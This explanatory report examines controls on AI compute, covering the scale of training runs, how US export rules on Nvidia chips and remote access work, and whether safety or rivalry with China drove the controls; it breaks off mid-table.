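# Safety and national-security reasons for controlling AI compute

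## What AI compute is and the main reasons given for controlling it

AI compute is the processing power of the specialised chips that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. The strongest models need so much of it that a government able to limit access to the chips can limit what anyone builds. Researchers who feared catastrophic accidents and misuse first proposed such limits. Since October 2022 the United States has imposed them, mainly to stay ahead of China, through export controls, which bar certain goods, software or services from going to certain foreign buyers without a government licence. The broader idea of using control over compute to steer how people develop and use AI is called compute governance. Its fullest early treatment is *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), by nineteen researchers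 from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes.

### Chips and training runs

Most of the work inside an AI model is matrix multiplication, which multiplies large grids of numbers and adds up the results. An ordinary processor handles a few of these operations at a time. A graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip first designed to draw images for games, has thousands of small cores that apply one instruction to many numbers at once. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) traces how Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, adapted its GPUs to AI. In 2017 Nvidia added "tensor cores", circuits specialised for matrix arithmetic. The first version could multiply two four-by-four grids and add a third in one tick of the chip's clock. Nvidia's data-centre chips have doubled their speed at the 16-bit arithmetic common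 in AI about every 1.43 years.

To train a model, a developer runs enormous amounts of text or other data through it while adjusting its internal numbers. The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, puts the peak speed of Nvidia's H800, a close relative of the widely used H100, at 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. It assumes that a training run achieves 15 to 35 per cent of that peak, because chips are idle much of the time until data reaches them.

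Take a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. That number was once a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply: a US executive order of 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, obliged developers to notify the government of runs above it. At 35 per cent of peak speed, the run needs

10²⁶ ÷ (0.35 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 2.9 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds,

or about 9,200 years on one chip. To finish in 100 days, a developer needs some 33,000 chips working together. At 15 per cent of peak speed the figure rises to 78,000.

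Actual training runs are roughly this large. Leaked data suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, for 90 to 100 days, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Grok 4's training run, the largest in Epoch AI's summary of known figures, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Training compute for frontier models, the most capable at a given time, has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. Clusters of more than 100,000 AI chips are now outgrowing single data centres because of limits on power and cooling (Shilov, 2026, *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters past single data centers*).

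Running a finished model takes chips too. One copy may need only a few dozen, but a popular service runs many copies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, and that over the year it divided its compute about evenly between research and serving users. OpenAI owns very little of this hardware and, like its competitor Anthropic, rents from cloud companies. Using chips in a data centre over a network, known as remote access, complicates any control that covers only the physical shipment of chips.

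### Why few firms can make the chips

Nvidia designs its chips but relies on other companies, mainly TSMC in Taiwan, to manufacture them. TSMC depends on machines that print circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes these machines, which took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of data-centre GPU design above 90 per cent. They put TSMC's share of contract manufacturing for the most advanced chips at about 90 per cent in 2020, with Samsung making the rest.

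More companies now design AI chips than did then. Peake, in *AI Chip Architectures*, notes that Google trains its Gemini models on its own chips and that Anthropic runs its Claude models on more than a million chips from Amazon. TSMC still makes most of these newer designs, so manufacturing remains a bottleneck, though it may not stay one. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that the period in which concentrated manufacturing makes control practical is already shrinking.

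For now, regulators can control compute in ways they cannot control data or algorithms, because the industry depends on physical equipment. Large data centres draw tens of megawatts and are hard to hide. Inspectors can count chips, and whoever holds the chips can cut off a user's access to them. By contrast, no one can recall a published algorithm once people have copied it. But Sastry and colleagues also point out that finding a data centre does not reveal what its chips are doing, and many data centres do no AI work.

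### How an export control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. An exporter starts with the Commerce Control List, which gives each sensitive item a code. Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090, and computers that contain them fall under 4A090. Whether a chip falls under 3A090 depends on its performance. The main measure, total processing performance, is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. The H800 in the example above scores about 989 × 16, or 15,800.

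Next, the exporter checks the destination and the buyer. China is one of several countries under a US arms embargo. Exporters need a licence to sell advanced AI chips anywhere in the world if the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those countries, as BIS confirmed in May 2026 guidance summarised by the law firm Hogan Lovells.

Officials then assess each licence application under a review policy. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless the applicant can show why they should not, whereas case-by-case review has no default. The difference is large in practice. In January 2026, for example, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* moved exports to China of Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips from presumed denial to case-by-case review, which the bureau expected to bring about 100 more applications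 a year. The exporter must certify, among other things, that American customers will face no delay and that shipments to China will not exceed half of those to US customers. The Chinese recipient must check who its own customers are, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips before export. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that the latest loosening could shrink the performance gap between restricted and unrestricted chips from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold.

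BIS also keeps a list of restricted companies, the Entity List. Suppliers need a licence to sell controlled goods to any company on it, which gives listed companies a reason to buy through affiliates. BIS wrote a rule extending the restrictions to affiliates of certain listed companies, but then suspended it for a year, until 9 November 2026 unless the suspension is extended (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

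Most AI chips are made in Taiwan, so these controls would achieve little if they applied only inside the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, BIS also claims authority over certain foreign goods made with American technology or software, and chip factories rely heavily on both. A separate provision covers foreign goods that contain more than a minimal share of controlled American parts. In November 2026 BIS issued a rule on remote access, which the law firm Morrison Foerster analyses in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). The rule still applies to foreign-made chips worldwide, and for data centres that serve Chinese companies it removes the exemption for chips with minimal American content. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre giving such companies more than 12 million units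 of total processing performance, which is equivalent to about 760 chips as fast as the H800.

Licence conditions are easier to write than to check. The controls depend on someone being able to confirm who uses a chip after its sale and notice if it passes through another country to a forbidden buyer, but, as Ansari observes, they don't provide a way to do either.

### Three rationales

The **safety rationale** for controlling compute is to prevent large-scale harm from AI, whoever builds it. Sastry and colleagues list harms such as biological weapons, mass surveillance, large influence campaigns, threats to international stability, and AI systems that cause damage in pursuit of goals their makers did not intend. At the extreme, the harms include human extinction. They argue for acting at the training stage because later action may fail. A finished model is a file that thieves can steal and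 others can run on comparatively few chips. Even one user could do damage far out of proportion to the compute involved, for instance by using a model to design a pathogen.

The same paper concedes that compute is an imperfect guide to danger. Some small, specialised models may be hazardous, and better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less compute. It recommends exempting small-scale computing from controls and periodically reviewing which technologies to control.

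The **national-security rationale** is the case for controlling compute to keep a rival state from gaining military, economic or technological strength. It also covers weapons of mass destruction. The November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), lists them alongside advanced conventional weapons, cyber-espionage, theft of algorithms and disinformation. (Following a presidential order, it uses "Super Intelligence" where earlier rules used "Artificial Intelligence".) This rationale differs from others in that the danger depends on who has the capability. The January rule gives the broader aim as the need to "maintain the United States' technological superiority", a goal that American companies advance when they build stronger models.

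The **commercial rationale** is the case for selling chips abroad to earn revenue and keep buyers dependent on American technology. It is mostly a reason to limit controls on compute, but officials cite it alongside security. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release for the November rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), commits the United States to "promoting the global adoption of American technology" while guarding against threats to its security. Some critics of the 2022 controls made a strategic version of the argument, that a China reliant on foreign suppliers was safer than one with a strong incentive to build its own industry. Huawei's use of an advanced Chinese-made chip in 2023 strengthened their case. Others replied that China had been seeking independence long before the controls.

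| | Safety rationale | National-security rationale | Commercial rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harm feared** | Catastrophe through misuse of AI or loss of control over it | A rival state gains military, economic or technological strength | American firms lose revenue and foreign buyers turn to other suppliers |
| **Whose conduct is the problem** | Any developer or user of dangerous AI, Americans included | The rival's government, armed forces and companies | Competing chipmakers, and US officials who restrict too much |
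| **What success looks like** | Nobody trains or releases a dangerous model without adequate safeguards | The United States keeps its lead | The world builds its AI on American chips and software |
| **When control should end** | When other safeguards suffice, or compute no longer tracks danger | When the rivalry ends, or the rival can make equivalent chips | When lost sales outweigh the benefit, or buyers can get equivalent chips elsewhere |

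The last row is an inference from the purpose of each rationale. If China learns to make equivalent chips, denying it American ones would no longer hold it back. The safety problem would remain, and there would be one more supplier to control.

### One sale, different buyers

Suppose an American company has an order for 50,000 H200 chips for a new data centre in Malaysia. If the chips ran for 100 days at 35 per cent of their peak speed, they could perform about 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, enough for a very large training run.

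If the buyer turns out to be a front for a Chinese weapons laboratory that wants help designing pathogens, all three rationales count against the sale, even the commercial one, because the revenue from a single order would not make up for the penalties and tighter rules that would probably follow.

Suppose the buyer is instead the Malaysian subsidiary of a Beijing company that plans to build an ordinary general-purpose model. The national-security rationale still calls for refusing the sale, and the January rule presumes denial, although the parent could qualify for case-by-case review if it ordered the same chips from the United States for a site in Shanghai. The commercial rationale favors selling before a competitor does. The safety rationale doesn't settle the question until someone establishes how the company will test the model, how well it will protect it from theft, and whether outsiders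 can check. Convincing answers would weaken the safety objection but leave the national-security objection largely intact.

In the final case, the same order comes from the subsidiary of a San Francisco company that plans the same training run with no safety testing. Malaysia is one of five countries for which the November rule adds a licence requirement, but Bureau of Industry and Security officials waive it for companies with American headquarters if the exporter reports the sale. The national-security and commercial rationales both support the sale, but the safety objection is as strong as it would be against a Beijing company with the same plan.

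A rule that treats the Beijing buyer and the San Francisco buyer differently is an actor-based control, because it depends on who would hold or use the compute. An activity-based control would depend on the training run and apply to both buyers. The November rule is activity-based in one small respect, since it exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops use to suggest products, from the restriction on remote access. None of the three rationales gives much reason to object to that exemption.

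### The questions and the evidence

People who want different things can therefore support the same export control, at least for a while. This raises the question of whether a control that a government adopts for competitive reasons also makes catastrophe less likely. Official documents and legal texts show what reasons governments give and what conduct they restrict, but the stated reasons may not be the real ones. Researchers can use formal models to work out when denying compute to a rival slows a dangerous race and when it speeds one up, but only under assumptions that may not hold. Measurements of China's chips and AI models test some of those assumptions, but nobody can observe how China would have developed without the controls. Advocates' testimony and surveys help explain why people who fear catastrophe so often argue in terms of rivalry.

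A second question is whether the controls hinder later agreements on compute. The evidence on this comes from the history of US–China talks and the responses of other countries. Engineering studies are relevant to mutual verification, the methods each party to an agreement can use to check that the other is keeping it. These studies can establish whether a verification device would work, but not whether Beijing or Washington would accept it.

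It is also unclear who ends up with the power to switch compute off. The candidates include the agencies that grant and refuse licences and the companies that run the data centres. Epoch AI estimates that five of these companies held around 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Statutes and regulations set out the formal powers, but how governments and agencies have used them, at home and abroad, is better evidence of whom those powers restrain.

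## How the stated reasons changed, from early research to November 2026

### Early research on compute

Control over AI hardware entered the safety literature as a question for later study. In February 2018, twenty-six researchers published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), which grew out of a workshop at Oxford a year earlier. They worried about deliberate misuse of AI, such as criminals automating hacking, terrorists arming consumer drones, and governments spying on their citizens. They left accidents to other researchers. They also excluded a "race to the bottom" on safety between competing groups, though they considered that threat urgent.

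Two open questions in their research agenda involved hardware. The first was whether chipmakers could build in features that prevent copying, restrict access or help auditors see what a chip has been doing. The second was when it would be feasible and appropriate to monitor the inputs to AI, including hardware, talent, code and data.

Brundage worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which was founded by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In a passage quoted in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, Bostrom thought a single company or small group was more likely to make a critical algorithmic breakthrough than to gain a similar advantage by controlling most of the world's computing power.

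Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) focused on a more specific danger, a stronger Chinese military. Ben Buchanan's 2020 paper for the center described data, algorithms and compute as an "AI triad" and considered what the triad meant for national-security strategy. Other CSET researchers examined 21,088 Chinese military procurement contracts from April to November 2020. Every purchase of AI chips in them specified an American product, according to Gregory Allen's essay for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, *Blocking China's Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security*.

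Sastry and colleagues published their safety case for governing compute in February 2024, sixteen months after the first controls, so it cannot have prompted those controls. They described what governments were already doing with compute as mostly geopolitical, and said they did not mean to suggest it was wise or effective. They warned that broadly denying a country chips could worsen international tensions, push that country to build its own industry, block beneficial uses there and concentrate power in the countries that kept their access. They called for research into more refined alternatives.

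### The 2022 speech and the first rule

On 16 September 2022, three weeks before the first controls, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, announced a change of strategy in a speech that the White House published as *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022). The United States had previously aimed to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in key technologies. Sullivan said it must now keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies as fundamental as advanced logic and memory chips.

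Sullivan gave economic reasons as well as military ones. He said sanctions had forced Russia to use chips from dishwashers in its military equipment. From this he concluded that export controls could not only prevent a transfer of technology but also impose costs on an adversary and, over time, weaken it on the battlefield. He had already discussed the rivalry with China a year earlier, in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2021), where he described how China's leaders, fearing that the internet would spread democracy, had set out to make it work for autocracy.

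Two weeks after the 2022 speech, Tarun Chhabra, the senior director for technology at the National Security Council, explained how officials chose what to restrict. According to the transcript in Brookings' *Global China* (2022), he saw no sense in restricting something that China could replicate overnight or buy from a firm in another country. Chipmaking equipment was a strong candidate because it is hard to copy. Sastry and colleagues' later case for compute governance rests partly on the same bottleneck. Officials and safety researchers thus chose the same means of control for much the same practical reasons, but for different purposes.

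The first controls followed on 7 October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) justified them by citing China's military modernisation, including its development of weapons of mass destruction, and its human rights abuses. The bureau wrote that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions and logistics, improve autonomous systems for radar and jamming, and run the calculations behind nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. It said China was also using AI to track its citizens "without regard for basic human rights".

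The bureau presented the rule as an extension of earlier measures. The rule tightened restrictions on 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List. Officials had listed four of them in February 2015 because they believed the organisations' supercomputers were contributing to work on nuclear explosives. They added five more in June 2019 over very fast supercomputers with military ties, and seven in April 2021 for supporting China's armed forces or its weapons programmes. The 2015 listings came three years before Brundage and colleagues raised the question of monitoring hardware.

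The chip restrictions were new in that they covered all of China. Some earlier controls applied only if an American company or citizen knew their work would contribute to a forbidden use. The bureau argued that China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which breaks down barriers between civilian industry and the armed forces, had made this hard to know.

The bureau's 2022 statement of purpose did not include Sullivan's aim of the largest possible lead. One public commenter nevertheless took the rule as a sign of the policy shift Sullivan had announced, and objected that the United States would struggle to keep such a lead if it acted alone and alienated its allies. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) replied that the controls were consistent with Sullivan's policy, but explained them by the speed at which technology useful for sensitive military activities was advancing. If the aim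 is to keep particular capabilities from an army, officials can in principle say when a chip is too weak to matter, but almost any useful chip is worth withholding if the aim is the largest possible lead.

### Frontier models enter the rules

In its October 2023 update, the bureau paid much more attention to AI models. It had found that chips not covered by the original limits could train models almost as well as the restricted chips, so it rewrote the limits. It singled out "large dual-use AI foundation models with capabilities of concern" and wrote that frontier models could help China design and use weapons of mass destruction and advanced conventional weapons. The military applications it listed included automatic target recognition, cyberattacks and guidance for hypersonic vehicles. Under the safety rationale, by contrast, such models could be dangerous no matter who has them.

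Sullivan later described the same shift in a 2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He said the "original impetus" for the controls was to avoid giving a serious competitor something it could use against the United States. By his account, generative AI then changed officials' view of which technologies to restrict, but not their purpose in restricting them.

In the public comments on the 2022 rule, one commenter disputed the military reasons for it, arguing that Chinese weapons mostly use older chips made in China, which American controls hardly affect. The bureau conceded that this might be true of some weapons, but said that hypersonic missiles and the supercomputers used to design weapons depend on advanced chips. Other commenters warned of lost sales and Chinese retaliation. The bureau answered that it had not imposed the controls to protect American trade, and that these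 concerns could not deter it from protecting national security.

### The H20 reversals and the H200 rule

The Trump administration dropped that position. After the 2023 update, Nvidia had designed a slower chip, the H20, that it could sell to China under the new limits. It was better suited to running finished models than to training new ones. In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 there. According to Nvidia's filing to investors, officials said that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer, a concern that went back to the 2022 rule. The Cairo Review offers a different explanation. It says the government and supporters of compute governance saw the H20 as the last hardware chokepoint, because reasoning systems and AI agents need so much computing power to run.

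In July the administration reversed its decision, and Nvidia announced that officials had assured it of licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in interviews that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip, that selling it would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, and that the decision was part of a trade deal over rare-earth magnets. In August President Trump confirmed that the government would take 15 per cent of the revenue. Sullivan, by then out of office, complained that this decision was inconsistent with the administration's AI Action Plan, which called for denying China high-end compute.

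The H20 was as useful to a weapons laboratory in July as it had been in April. Officials may have decided that the danger was smaller than they had thought, but Lutnick's remarks suggest that they gave more weight to trade and to China's dependence on American suppliers.

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell China the much faster H200, with the government taking 25 per cent. Under the January 2026 rule that followed, the Bureau of Industry and Security would consider applications to export chips scoring up to 21,000 on its measure of processing performance, provided their memory bandwidth was below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 scores about 15,800, more than three times the 4,800 at which the strictest category began in 2023. The bureau had described the chips in that category that year as those of "the greatest national security and foreign policy concern".

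Besides limiting supply and requiring independent testing, the conditions restrict who may use the chips. The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for a military or intelligence user, or for a nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons programme. It must also describe the buyer's physical security and list any customers from China, Russia, Iran or five other places who will use the chips remotely. The bureau says it will routinely check what exporters certify.

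This arrangement assumes that exporters and officials can separate civilian buyers from military ones. The bureau had imposed country-wide controls in 2022 partly because it thought they often could not. Sullivan still held that view in the 2025 interview, when he said there was no meaningful way to allow chips for one purpose in China and forbid them for another. The bureau did not explain in the 2026 rule what had made the distinction easier to draw.

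One condition might also appeal to someone worried about catastrophe. If the buyer rents out its chips, the exporter must verify that models trained on them will go only to parties that the licence application disclosed or the bureau approved. Taken literally, this would stop a customer from publishing its model for anyone to download, and so keep a dangerous model from spreading. But the rule does not require anyone to test whether a model is dangerous, so a buyer that meets the other conditions can train whatever it likes. When the bureau tightened the controls again in November 2026, with its rule on remote access, it once more cited weapons, espionage and other hostile uses.

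### Did the safety case cause the controls?

If fear of accidents or catastrophe had driven the controls, the official texts ought to contain some sign of it. They contain very little.

| Document | References to accidental or catastrophic AI risk |
|---|---|
| Sullivan's speech, September 2022 | None. AI comes up four times, twice as part of a proper name. |
| Bureau of Industry and Security, October 2022 | None in the statement of purpose, which concerns deliberate use by the Chinese state. |
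| Bureau of Industry and Security, October 2023 | The bureau agrees with a commenter that unmonitored AI could fall into the wrong hands and threaten "the world at large". Its own case for the update is military. |
| Bureau of Industry and Security, January 2026 | None. The word "safety" appears once, in a description of what testing laboratories do. |

Even the commenter in the third row supported the controls because they addressed military uses of computers. Weapons of mass destruction, which appear throughout the rules, could cause a catastrophe, but the rules treat them as weapons that China might build or improve. The rules don't cover the possibility that an American company loses control of a model or releases one that helps terrorists.

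An essay in the Cairo Review traces the controls partly to the safety movement, where compute governance became popular among researchers trying to make AI systems do what their developers intend. It also traces them to a belief among Washington policymakers that the United States could hold back China by controlling "choke point" technologies. According to the essay, a general concern about misuse turned into a concern about China in 2021 and 2022, and CSET played a central part in that change. Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work, also funded CSET, and several former CSET officials went on to shape the controls from the White House and the Commerce Department.

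In his CSIS essay, Allen starts instead with Chinese policy. In 2014 China announced subsidies of more than $100 billion for its chip industry, and in 2015 it adopted a plan to replace imported chips with Chinese ones. Its armed forces began pushing to adopt AI in 2017 and needed chips that no Chinese company made, so the government bought American chips while it tried to develop substitutes. American rules already forbade sales to military users, but Chinese resellers got around them. In Allen's account, the October 2022 controls were meant to stop both the buying and the development of substitutes by cutting off the chips and the machines to make them.

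Both accounts come from people with a stake in the policy. The Cairo Review article, by a participant in international dialogues on AI, blames the controls for obstructing cooperation on safety. Allen defends the controls as overdue. The Cairo Review article stresses that the leading Chinese AI developers are civilian companies with little or no connection to the military, while Allen cites contracts that show the military buying chips. Both can be true, in which case the argument for a country-wide ban depends heavily on how often chips sold to civilians reach the armed forces.

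The dates support Allen's view of the purpose. American officials were restricting Chinese supercomputing on military grounds in 2015, and Sullivan was presenting technology as a contest with Chinese autocracy by mid-2021. These documents contain no evidence that officials ever went through a stage of worrying about misuse regardless of who was responsible. The Cairo Review also makes the 2018 report on malicious use sound more like a blueprint for compute controls than it was, describing it as an exploration of compute that highlighted its importance. The report's research agenda included hardware as one of many subjects for further study.

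The Cairo Review essay makes a stronger case about how the idea reached government, since a former think-tank researcher can bring a proposal into office without citing its source. But the essay does not name the former CSET officials or say what each of them did. A background at CSET also does not show that someone's main worry was catastrophe, because the centre's best-known evidence on chips concerned the Chinese military. Allen relies on that evidence for his rival account.

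Allen's career shows how hard it is to sort people into two camps. He helped write the 2018 report. Near the end of his CSIS essay, he cites a 2023 statement by AI researchers and executives that compared the risks of AI to those of pandemics and nuclear war, and argues that an AI-enabled authoritarian superpower would make none of these risks easier to manage. There he uses the safety argument to support a policy he has already defended on military grounds.

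The official silence on catastrophe is weaker evidence of officials' private views than it seems, because the bureau must justify export controls with reasons that fit its legal powers. It describes its primary objective as protecting national security and foreign policy interests, so an official who privately feared human extinction would probably still have written about Chinese missiles. Sullivan was under no such constraint in his speech, so his silence is stronger evidence.

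The Biden administration was also willing to give safety reasons for rules on compute when it had them. On 30 October 2023, thirteen days after the update to the export controls, Biden signed the executive order on large training runs. According to Sastry and colleagues, the order required developers to give the government the results of their safety tests. The order is good evidence of the administration's thinking in late 2023, but weaker evidence of its thinking in October 2022, before ChatGPT was released, when fewer officials would have been considering such risks.

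Sullivan's later account supports the same conclusion. The host of The Cognitive Revolution said he took existential risk more seriously than Sullivan seemed to, and pressed him on what the controls were for. Sullivan explained them by the advantage they gave the United States over China, although that audience would have welcomed hearing that they were partly a precaution against catastrophe. He said that he took the existential questions seriously but found them "too imponderable at the moment" to be his focus. However, he was recalling decisions almost three years old and speaking for himself, and other officials may have had other reasons.

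Most plausibly, safety researchers helped make compute a familiar policy tool, and officials used it for a purpose they already had. The published texts support the claim about officials much better than the claim about researchers. They show which reasons officials were willing to defend in public, but not how much each reason mattered or which ones officials kept private. Internal memos, early drafts of the 2022 rule and testimony from the people who wrote it would be better evidence of where the idea came from.

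## What the rules restrict: who holds compute or what is done with it

Restrictions on compute can be actor-based, depending on who holds or uses it, or activity-based, depending on the work. The legal texts of the chip controls settle which kind a restriction is, whatever officials intended. American export lawyers use the older terms "end user" and "end use" for the same distinction, and both appear in the title of Part 744 of the export regulations, reproduced in BIS's *Control Policy* (2024). Part 744's opening sections depend on what the buyer plans to do, restricting exports for nuclear work, rockets and drones, and chemical and biological weapons, although the nuclear section exempts a list of friendly countries.

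Most rules on AI compute restrict both who holds it and what is done with it. The January 2026 rule on the H200, for instance, sets conditions for buyers in China and also excludes weapons programmes. One way to classify a rule is to change one fact at a time. The rule is at least partly actor-based if the outcome would change for a different company planning the same work, and at least partly activity-based if it would change for the same company planning different work.

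### The headquarters test

American chip controls rely mainly on where a company has its headquarters. Since November 2023, buyers with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country have needed a licence. The embargo list, "Country Group D:5" in the regulations, has more than 20 members, including China, Iran and North Korea, as Johnson notes in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). The test does not affect most of the world's buyers, which fits the Bureau of Industry and Security's 2023 statement that it had tried not to interfere unduly with commercial trade.

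The legal status of the headquarters test became uncertain in 2025. That January, the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences for advanced chips worldwide and moved the test into this larger scheme. In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and exporters asked BIS whether the headquarters test had lapsed too. BIS answered on 31 May 2026 that the test still applied because it was older than the Diffusion Rule, as Rosenbaum and Levitt explain in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

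The guidance let "bona fide operators" of existing data centres keep using and servicing their chips "until further notice" if they otherwise complied with the regulations. BIS did not define the term, so an operator could not be sure from the text that it qualified. Nineteen days before the guidance, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, had found that the 2025 announcement was a rule that BIS should have submitted to Congress. For a year, the printed regulations contained a worldwide licence requirement that officials did not intend to enforce and a headquarters test that they did. Legal text is therefore better evidence of what a government has claimed the power to restrict than of what it restricts in practice.

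### Remote access after November 2026

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could avoid the headquarters test by renting computing power. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, BIS concluded in January 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that its regulations did not cover supplying computing power through the cloud. A data-centre owner from outside the embargoed countries could therefore buy chips and rent them to Chinese customers. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* gives the example of Megaspeed International, which used billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to build data centres across Southeast Asia and sold the capacity to large Chinese technology companies.

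BIS announced its rule on remote access on 16 November 2026 and published it three days later. The rule restricts the supply of chips to data centres that offer remote use, rather than declaring remote use itself an export. A new section, § 744.24, requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if the supplier has "knowledge" that they will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies that meet the headquarters test. In export law, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so a supplier cannot protect itself by not asking.

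The section covers indirect as well as direct access, so a data centre cannot avoid it by renting to a reseller that serves Chinese customers. The limit of 12 million units of total processing performance applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones, meaning sites that share resources and balance workloads as one system. The control still applies after the chips are delivered. Morrison Foerster point out that an owner needs a licence if it later begins serving Chinese companies above the limit, even if it took no part in the original sale.

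Data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership or control by people in the embargoed countries or Macau. Establishing who a customer is and who owns it is called a know-your-customer check. A company's owners and headquarters can be in different countries, however. If a Singapore start-up has a Chinese investor with a 30 per cent stake, the check should reveal the investor, but the licence requirement depends on where the start-up and its ultimate parent have their headquarters. The supplier would have to judge whether the Singapore office really runs the company.

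Data centres that were already serving such companies above the limit before the rule appeared have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Those that fail to do so "face future export restrictions", so an operator may lose its supply of new chips. Morrison Foerster says the rule also makes contestable claims about the legal status of some of these earlier arrangements. BIS issued the rule in "interim final" form, which let it take effect before the public could comment. Comments are due by 19 January 2027, and the firm advises companies to consider commenting on the 12-million limit and the method of adding up linked sites.

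The rule has other activity-based elements besides the exemption for commercial recommender systems. Officials will review licence applications case by case, so they can take the planned work into account. The dangers that the Bureau of Industry and Security cites, such as weapons design and cyber-espionage, are also activities. But whether anyone has to apply depends on where the customer is headquartered. A data centre needs a licence to rent 10,000 chips to a Chinese company for forecasting typhoons, but § 744.24 does not apply if a San Francisco company rents the same chips to build hacking tools.

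The waiver for American companies in Malaysia also applies in the other four newly licensed countries (Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil) on condition of monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

The location of the chips also matters. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) observe in *No Red Flags* that Chinese companies may legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. The chips never leave the country, so they are not exported. A Chinese developer can therefore be subject to the control in Johor, Malaysia, but not when using the same compute for the same work in Texas.

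### Compute thresholds

Laws that use compute thresholds regulate models according to how much compute was used to train them. Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties apply to any company that puts such a model on the European market, wherever it is based. A developer may argue that its model lacks these capabilities, and the Commission may extend the duties to a model below the threshold by designating it.

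American orders and laws have mostly set the threshold at 10²⁶ training operations. The 2023 executive order used that figure for general models but a threshold a thousand times lower, 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, because a small, specialised model might help someone design a pathogen. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, also use 10²⁶ to define frontier models. California's requirements also depend on who the developer is, as only those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a full framework for managing catastrophic risks.

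Under these laws, a developer that crosses the threshold may still train its model but has to test, report or publish. An export control can prevent the training run from starting by denying the developer compute.

The export regulations briefly contained a compute threshold of their own. BIS's 2025 *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which the Trump administration declined to enforce, restricted exports of both chips and model weights, the internal numbers that make up a finished model. The control on weights applied to closed models, those whose weights the developer has not published, if training had taken at least 10²⁶ operations. The November 2026 rule removed this control and extended the provision that depended on headquarters.

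Sastry and colleagues proposed that cloud providers identify their customers and report very large uses of compute to the government, so that it could learn about large runs without relying entirely on developers. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a narrower version, which would require American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report any that trained a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity. This proposal also mixed the two kinds of control, because it would not have required providers to report an American customer training the same model.

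### One training run, three users

Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 100 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, on 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. With *N* parameters and *D* tokens, the run needs about

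6*ND* = 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

On 10,000 chips of the H100's speed, at 40 per cent of their peak, it takes

9 × 10²⁴ ÷ (10,000 × 0.4 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 2.3 million seconds,

or about 26 days. The chips have a combined processing performance of about 158 million units, 13 times the limit in the November rule.

| | American company | Chinese company, in China | Chinese company's subsidiary, renting in Malaysia |
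|---|---|---|---|
| **US export controls** | No licence at home. In Malaysia, an exemption if the supplier files reports. | The supplier needs a licence, which officials consider case by case for this class of chip. | The supplier or the data centre needs a licence, which officials consider case by case. |
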